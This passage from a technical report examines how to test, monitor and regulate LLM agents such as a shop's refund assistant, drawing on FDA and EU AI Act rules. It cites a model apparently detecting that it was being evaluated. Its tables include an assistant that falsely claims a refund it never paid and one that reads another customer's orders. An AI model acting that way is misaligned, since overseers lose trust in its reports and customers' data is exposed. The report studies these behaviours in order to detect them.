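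Chawla and Koul built six such cases: a refund that used an order number as its amount, an invoice in the wrong currency, a trade that confused dollars with shares, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account, and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and a version with harmless changes. A test that took every output from the record failed all three versions, because it never ran the new tool.

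Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions. This confirms the recording mechanism works, but the models in these cases were simulations with fixed replies, so the experiment did not involve a live model. Each case also had only three steps, and the same people wrote the faults, the repairs and the tests.

The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". The tests detected 51 of them. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but no test based on these recordings could have detected 110 of those changes. Each recording contains only one input, so the 4,127-dollar case cannot show whether the limit works at 101 dollars, or that order 85 could still receive a mistaken refund of 85 dollars.

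Replay also cannot predict what a new model will do, because the recorded decisions came from the old one. If the new model would have looked up the order first or asked the customer a question, the recording contains no response to that action, and the rest of it no longer applies. Engineers can give the new model the recorded context from just before the mistake and sample its next action many times. This shows whether the model would repeat the mistake from that point, but not how often it would get there, so testing a new model still requires live runs in a simulated shop.

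Engineers can use this approach before a failure occurs. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at BMW and AWS that, like the 18 tests of the refund workflow, replace the model with fixed replies. They also check the resulting trace. Such tests can cover situations that have not occurred yet, but the engineers who write them may not think of the odd requests that real models make.

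### Answer, final state and trajectory

A tester must also decide whether each run passed. They can read the final answer, inspect the state of the databases afterwards, or examine the whole trajectory, and each method misses some faults.

| What the refund assistant does | Check of the answer | Check of the final state | Check of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have paid a refund that it never paid | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
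| Pays the right amount without checking that the customer is entitled to it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Pays correctly but promises free returns for life | Catches it if the checker knows the policy | Misses it | Catches it only if it includes the answer |
| Reads another customer's orders and does not use them | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Sends an email that the connector secretly copies to an outsider | Misses it | Catches it only if it records outside effects | Misses it if the trace contains only the agent's calls |

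State checks are a good basis for a test suite because an agent can pass them by any route to the right result. Li and colleagues also use them to reject unwanted extra changes, such as an update to another customer's record. But Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass their state check even if it processes a return without the confirmation the policy requires. Skipping that step may usually do no harm but occasionally cost the shop money.

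In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compared judging only the final reply with judging the whole trajectory on a simulated refund desk. A script handled requests correctly, and a program then planted one fault in each of 300 copies of its runs. The test set combined these with 100 correct runs. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was unchanged. A language model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. When given the whole trajectory and instructions to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs.

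The step-checking model was much worse at checking the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model always flagged one of the four, but flagged the other three only once in 42 attempts. A company that moves from checking answers to checking trajectories therefore still needs to check answers separately.

Trajectory rules can also be too strict. Mohammadi tried a rule that required tools to be used in a set order. In scripted runs, it caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms. But when a real agent handled requests, the rule rejected 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks. The shop should require an order only where it matters, such as checking eligibility before making a payment.

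### Measuring an automated judge

Developers who use a second language model as a *judge* of qualities that code can't check, such as the clarity of an explanation, need to know how often the judge is wrong.

Simple agreement with people is a poor measure. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge of simulated users agreed with a human on 77 of 100 runs. But the human had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed 90 times. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

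κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here was about 0.73, so kappa was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Matching totals can also mislead. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a judge and human graders each passed 29 of 245 runs, but only 22 runs passed both. The judge passed seven runs that the humans failed and failed seven that they passed. Such a judge may be acceptable for comparing two agents' averages, but not for deciding whether a particular customer received the right treatment.

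Two rates describe a judge better: the share of bad runs it flags and the share of good runs it flags by mistake. A high detection rate is not informative without the false-alarm rate. A small model in Mohammadi's tests flagged 99% of the faults but also flagged every correct run. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when faults are rare. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. (The rule of three gives 3% because it allows for error in one direction only.) At a rate of 3.6%, if 5% of real conversations contained a fault, only about 55% of the judge's alarms would be real.

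To measure both rates, the shop can have experienced staff label a random sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 5% of conversations are bad, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten bad ones, too few to measure detection well. The shop can add conversations with planted faults, though a judge may find these easier or harder to spot than natural ones. It can then correct the judge's count:

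true fault rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For example, if the judge flags 12% of conversations, detects 80% of bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. The shop has to measure the judge's error rates again when it changes the assistant's model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rates depend on the trajectories the judge reads, so developers can't assume the same rates for a different agent.

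A judge's findings are useful only if someone acts on them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic release check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, including 114 about problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The release check did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. Planting one obvious fault and checking whether the release stopped would have shown that the judge's scores had no effect on the release check.

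### Combinations of versions

Each of these tests covers only one configuration. Even if its code stays the same, the refund assistant has six parts that can change: prompts, model, data, tools, memory and permissions. If each has three versions in use or under consideration, there are 3⁶ = 729 configurations. Testing them all at 300 runs each would take 218,700 runs.

*Pairwise testing* is an established way to reduce this number. It selects configurations so that every version of each part appears at least once with every version of every other part. Six parts form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, for a total of 135. Each configuration covers 15 of these, and as few as 12 well-chosen configurations can cover them all. Such a set would include the new prompt with the old model, a combination that often runs unintentionally for a few hours during a release.

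Pairwise testing can miss faults that need three particular versions together, because 12 configurations include at most 240 of the 540 possible three-version combinations. It would also miss conflicts between two lines of the same prompt, because it treats the whole prompt as a single part. Even when a configuration includes the faulty combination, the test may not expose the fault. For example, the clearing fault in Claude Code would have gone undetected in any configuration if the test sessions had no idle hour.

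Memory and data fit this scheme least well because they change continuously rather than having three distinct versions. The shop has to choose representative states, such as an empty memory, a typical one and one with contradictory notes. It should always test the exact configuration it plans to release, and use the pairwise set to look for problems in other configurations.

### What monitoring adds

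Test conditions may still differ from real use. The simulated customers in Li and colleagues' benchmark are cooperative and never change their goals, while real customers sometimes do less than a tester expects and sometimes more. OpenAI also found signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected it was being evaluated, which is another reason to be cautious about test results.

Monitoring measures how the assistant performs with real customers, live data and the memory it has accumulated. It also covers far more cases than a test suite can. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 test runs, but in a shop with 500 conversations a day it will occur about once every two days. Engineers can turn the trace left by each occurrence into a replay test.

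The drawback, as Bhardwaj notes, is that the evidence consists of things that have already happened to customers. Suppose the assistant's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. The shop needs about 2,900 conversations with the new version to detect this reliably, which takes almost six days. By then, about 87 customers will have had a failure that the old version would have avoided. If the shop gives the new version to a tenth of its customers and compares them with the rest, about 1,700 conversations are enough and avoidable failures drop to about 51, but the comparison takes 34 days. Gradual release is much better at catching large faults than small ones. If the success rate fell to 40%, the first day's 50 conversations would almost certainly reveal it.

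These calculations assume that the shop knows which conversations failed. A duplicate payment shows up in the accounts. But if the system wrongly tells a customer that it is too late to return faulty headphones, the customer may give up, and the trace will look like an ordinary refusal. To find such cases, staff have to read a random sample of conversations, including those that led to no alarm or complaint.

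## Managing change under rules: medical devices and the EU AI Act

A test result or monitoring figure describes one configuration. If the shop edits the refund assistant's prompt, it has to decide which results still apply. Makers of medical devices have less freedom. In the United States, they generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Applying again for every retrained model would be slow, so the FDA can agree to specified changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*.

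The shop can borrow from both the medical device rules and the EU's AI Act, because they address the same problem of managing change. This is true even though the refund assistant is not a medical device and the Act almost certainly doesn't class it as high-risk.

### A plan in three parts

FDA's current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced a December 2024 version. Both versions divide the plan into the same three parts, which FDA's webinar on the earlier version, *Final Guidance* (2025), explains in detail.

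The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes, each specific enough to test. It states whether a person or software will make each change, and whether it will apply to every copy of the device or only to those at some sites. Suitable changes include retraining a model to improve its accuracy, accepting the same kind of signal from a new source, and adapting the device to a group of patients for whom more data has become available. The FDA advises makers to keep the list short.

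The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. It fixes the pass criteria beforehand, so the maker can't lower them after a disappointing result.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows why the combined effect needs assessing, since each change had looked beneficial on its own.

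The FDA's worked example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The maker's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly passes over) stay above set levels. Retraining makes processing 20% faster without reducing accuracy, so the maker can release the new version and record the change in its own files. Later the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover doses, and the change could affect safety, so the maker has to apply again.

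A change therefore falls within the plan only if it is on the list and the maker has followed the protocol and met its criteria. If retraining had made the system faster but less sensitive than the plan allows, the listed change would have fallen outside the plan too.

### What the plan does not cover

Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Makers handle smaller changes through their quality systems. A planned change must keep the device within its intended use and should generally not change its approved medical indications. Each plan applies to one version of the device. If the maker makes a significant change to that version outside the plan, the new application must include the plan again.

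The FDA guidance fits a company that trains its own model better than one that rents a language model. A protocol is supposed to describe data management and retraining, but a company that rents its model controls neither. Such a company could still plan a move from one named model version to another and specify the tests for that move. A plan to accept whatever the supplier releases next would probably be too vague, because the FDA wants changes that a manufacturer can verify.

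In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that changes to prompts, retrieval, guardrails and models can change these devices, and that a model supplier may start the change. The options it is considering range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA permission before each change. The consultancy Innolitics, in its commentary *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), quotes the paper as saying that evaluation should cover "the final user-facing device, as configured" for real use, rather than the model alone.

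The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for the next 12 months.

There are also few examples to learn from. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a system the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model holds the conversation and decisions follow a fixed protocol. Both can be right, since a cleared device may not be on sale. UpDoc's design resembles the workflow version of the refund assistant, and it presumably made the maker's case easier for the same reason.

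### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its *provider*, the company that develops it or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and security.

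Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change made after a system is placed on the market or put into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose that was assessed. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

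This resembles the FDA's plan, but FDA staff review that plan, whereas many providers of high-risk systems under the Act carry out their own assessment, so nobody outside the company may have examined the planned changes. The US trigger is a change that *could* significantly affect safety or effectiveness, while the EU definition depends on whether an unplanned change actually affects compliance or purpose, which a company may not know until it has tested the changed system.

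The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, the deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

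### When the deployer or the supplier makes the change

Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applications, a use the EU AI Act lists as high-risk. The employer adds a line to the prompt telling the system to prefer recent experience. It also adds old job descriptions to the document collection and connects an email tool so that the system can send rejections. The supplier of the underlying model then releases a new version.

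The email tool is the clearest case. A system that ranked applications for a recruiter to read now rejects applicants by itself, which could alter its purpose and weaken human oversight. The prompt change is harder to judge. If the provider offered a field for local preferences and assessed a range of them, it foresaw this kind of change. If not, the change is substantial only if it affects compliance, perhaps by lowering the ranking of parents who have returned from leave. The Act sets no general threshold for the size of such an effect. The employer would need to compare rankings with and without the added line, but may lack the data or access to do so.

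Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over necessary information. An employer could unknowingly take on these duties by adding one sentence to the prompt. Claude Code's length limit shows how easily this could happen, since that single line reduced quality even though several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong.

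A new document collection raises a similar question and is harder to predict. A provider can foresee that employers will add documents, but not what every document will say. The provider could limit the collection to certain file types and test representative examples. It is still unclear whether a misleading job description within those limits counts as a planned change.

The provider of a high-risk system remains responsible for it when the model supplier makes the change. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This helps with planned releases, but not with faults the supplier hasn't noticed, such as those in Anthropic's serving system in 2025. The Act's definition of substantial modification also doesn't specify who must make the change, so a supplier's update could qualify even if the provider changed nothing.

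Medical groups in the United States want the makers of generative AI devices to be responsible for them, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is persuasive for the device as sold. But if a hospital adds its own treatment guidelines, only the hospital knows what they say and when they changed. A workable contract would fix the model version, require notice of updates, and specify who repeats which tests after each kind of change.

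### A claim, an argument and evidence

An *assurance case* sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers of safety-critical systems have long used such cases, and Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes methods that extend them to machine learning. Companies most often leave out the argument. A folder of passed tests contains evidence, but a reader can't tell which claim each test supports or what would still be true if one failed.

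The shop could claim that *the assistant cannot cause more than 100 dollars in refunds on one order without staff approval*. The limit covers the whole order because a limit on each payment would let the assistant refund the 150-dollar jacket in two parts without approval.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can move money only through the refund function | A nightly search for every key it can reach, with a list of what each key allows | A gift-card tool, or an old key in a file |
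| The function adds up earlier refunds and rejects a total above 100 dollars without approval | Tests at $100.00 and $100.01, at $100 followed by $50, and with two requests at the same moment | A refund in another currency |
| The assistant cannot create an approval or raise the limit | Attempts to do both with the assistant's own key, all refused | A staff account that the assistant can use |
| The live function is the one the shop tested | Matching hashes of the tested and live code | A repair made directly on the live server |

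The test with two simultaneous requests is easy to forget. If both requests read the order's total as zero before either payment is made, the customer receives 200 dollars.

No step depends on what the model decides, so nobody has to run the model. The shop can change the model and keep this evidence, provided that the change adds no new tool or key. The claim is deliberately narrow. It would still hold if the shop gave a 90-dollar refund to someone it owed nothing, or if staff approved the wrong requests.

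A second claim, that *the assistant applies the returns policy correctly*, needs different evidence because it depends on judgement. The shop has to state a rate, such as "at least 95% of return requests like those of the past three months", and measure it on a random sample that experienced staff have judged. If the assistant handles 291 of 300 requests correctly, its measured rate is 97%, but the 95% confidence interval of about 94.4% to 98.4% doesn't support the claim because it extends below 95%. The same rate on a sample of 600, with 582 correct, would support the claim because the interval narrows to about 95.3% to 98.1%.

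Even then, the argument holds only if the sample resembles next month's requests, the staff's judgements are right, and the configuration stays the same. After Christmas, when customers return gifts without receipts, the requests may no longer resemble the sample, even though nobody has changed the system.

Mixing up the two kinds of evidence is an easy mistake. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes to prevent it by limiting in advance what each source of evidence may establish:

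TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here e is a piece of evidence, properties(e) is what it is supposed to show, and Cap(source(e)) is what its source is able to show. The evidence counts only for properties that appear in both. A unit test of the refund function can therefore support the limit but not the correct use of the policy, regardless of what is written in its report. Koch's stricter rule that any contradictory failure defeats a claim suits the limit well. For the policy claim, the shop would have to treat the whole sample as one piece of evidence, because otherwise a single wrong answer would defeat a claim that allows 5% of answers to be wrong.

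### What each change invalidates

Koch also ties evidence to the exact state that produced it and lists what would invalidate it, such as a new model, tool, policy or environment. In simplified form, a piece of evidence e survives a change if:

D(e) ∩ Δ = ∅

D(e) is the set of parts the evidence depends on, Δ is the set of parts that changed, and ∅ means they have no parts in common. The evidence for the refund limit depends on the refund code, tools and permissions, while the evidence for the policy claim depends on almost every part.

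The following change table for the refund assistant is an illustration with invented conditions, not a standard. A real shop would set its own conditions before making any change.

| What changes | Evidence it invalidates | Tests to repeat | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt:** a new or deleted line | Policy accuracy, tone and promises to customers | Staff-judged cases, several runs each, including long and resumed conversations | Accuracy for any type of case falls below its minimum |
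| **Model:** a new version or setting | All measured rates, including an automated judge's error rates | All behavioural tests, including injections, lost restrictions and unreported errors | Any minimum is missed, or unauthorized requests become more common |
| **Documents:** a new, revised or withdrawn policy | Search results, and accuracy on related questions | Fixed search questions and cases with updated answers | A required passage drops out, or a withdrawn one still appears |
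| **Tools:** new code, a new description or a new host | Records of the tool's effects and of how the model uses it; the refund limit if the tool can move money | Contract tests that record all effects, and ordinary tasks with every tool available | Any effect falls outside the allowed set |
| **Memory:** a new way of storing or merging notes, or a month of new notes | Results from older copies of the memory | The same questions with live and empty memory, and tests with planted markers | One customer's marker reaches another, or live memory lowers accuracy by more than 2 points |
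| **Permissions:** a new key or a different limit | The refund limit and the separation of test and live systems | Attempts with every reachable key, and payments at the new limit | Any key allows an action that is not on the approved list |

Memory needs retesting on set dates as well as after particular events, because it changes with every conversation. The shop cannot rebuild its evidence after each one, so it has to accept test results that are up to a month old.

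Undoing a change is harder than it looks in the last column. If the shop restores the old model but keeps a prompt it has since rewritten for the new one, it creates a combination that nobody has tested. It should restore the whole earlier configuration where it can. If the supplier has retired the old model or the old returns policy no longer applies, the safe fallback is to send return requests to staff. Restoring an old copy of the memory can also bring back a note that a customer has asked the shop to delete.

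The shop may not know what changed, especially at a supplier. When information about dependencies is missing, Koch recommends more retesting for higher-risk work and never treating the missing information as proof that nothing changed. If the daily test results drop without explanation, the shop should follow the row for a new model. Koch presents the scheme as a design and doesn't claim to have shown that it makes real systems safer.

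### How often to reassess

The strongest reason to reassess regulated software continuously, as Zhou describes, is that earlier validation may no longer hold even if the code is unchanged. Innolitics goes further and argues that monitoring works better than a study before launch. Such a study measures one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the device, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that makers rerun their tests every night to catch unannounced model changes.

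In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter lists possible monitoring methods, including repeated benchmarks, clinician review of samples and checks for declining performance.

Innolitics calls the answer "lopsided", but the evidence doesn't support that much confidence, and the company sells services to device makers, who would save money on studies before launch. Some failures that monitoring finds will already have harmed patients. Accepting fewer studies before launch in return for monitoring makes sense for a device whose mistakes a clinician can notice and correct, but much less sense for one that starts an irreversible treatment.

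Research offers limited help with how to do the reassessment. Mirto and colleagues assigned 105 of their 262 papers mainly to the behaviour of agents and only 14, about 5%, to whether evidence stays valid over time. Their mapping study counts and classifies publications without judging their quality. One reviewer screened the papers, and each counted only under its main topic, so some of the 105 may also discuss change over time. About 80% of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the shares may shift quickly. The count suggests that a company looking for an established way to decide when its results expire will find few studies to choose from.

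The most obvious objection is the staff time required. Judging 600 conversations at five minutes each takes 50 hours, and a team that edits its prompt twice a week can't do that for every edit. It can run code checks every night, use an automated judge on a smaller set for each prompt change, and have staff judge the full sample only for a new model or a major policy change. Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. A nightly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 18 a year even if nothing is wrong, and staff may start to ignore alarms.

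Documentation requirements can also do harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the costs, but the concern is reasonable. If correcting a misleading sentence in a prompt takes three weeks of documentation, a team may leave the sentence in place or describe a large change as a small one. The FDA's plan avoids some of this burden by settling the method once for several changes, although a good plan takes a lot of work to write.

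The hardest objection is that suppliers hold much of the evidence. A device maker can measure how its product behaves with a new model, but it can't see what the supplier changed or which failures the supplier knows about. The FDA has suggested a voluntary *master file*. A model developer would use it to give the agency confidential information, such as the sources of its training data, known failures in healthcare and promises to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications without reading it, but they would still have to show that their own device works. Innolitics points out that the paper acknowledges suppliers' "limited incentive to disclose".

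The shop has even less influence over a large model supplier than a device maker does, and no regulator reads the supplier's confidential file for the shop. It therefore has to rely mainly on its own tests and on limits set in code.
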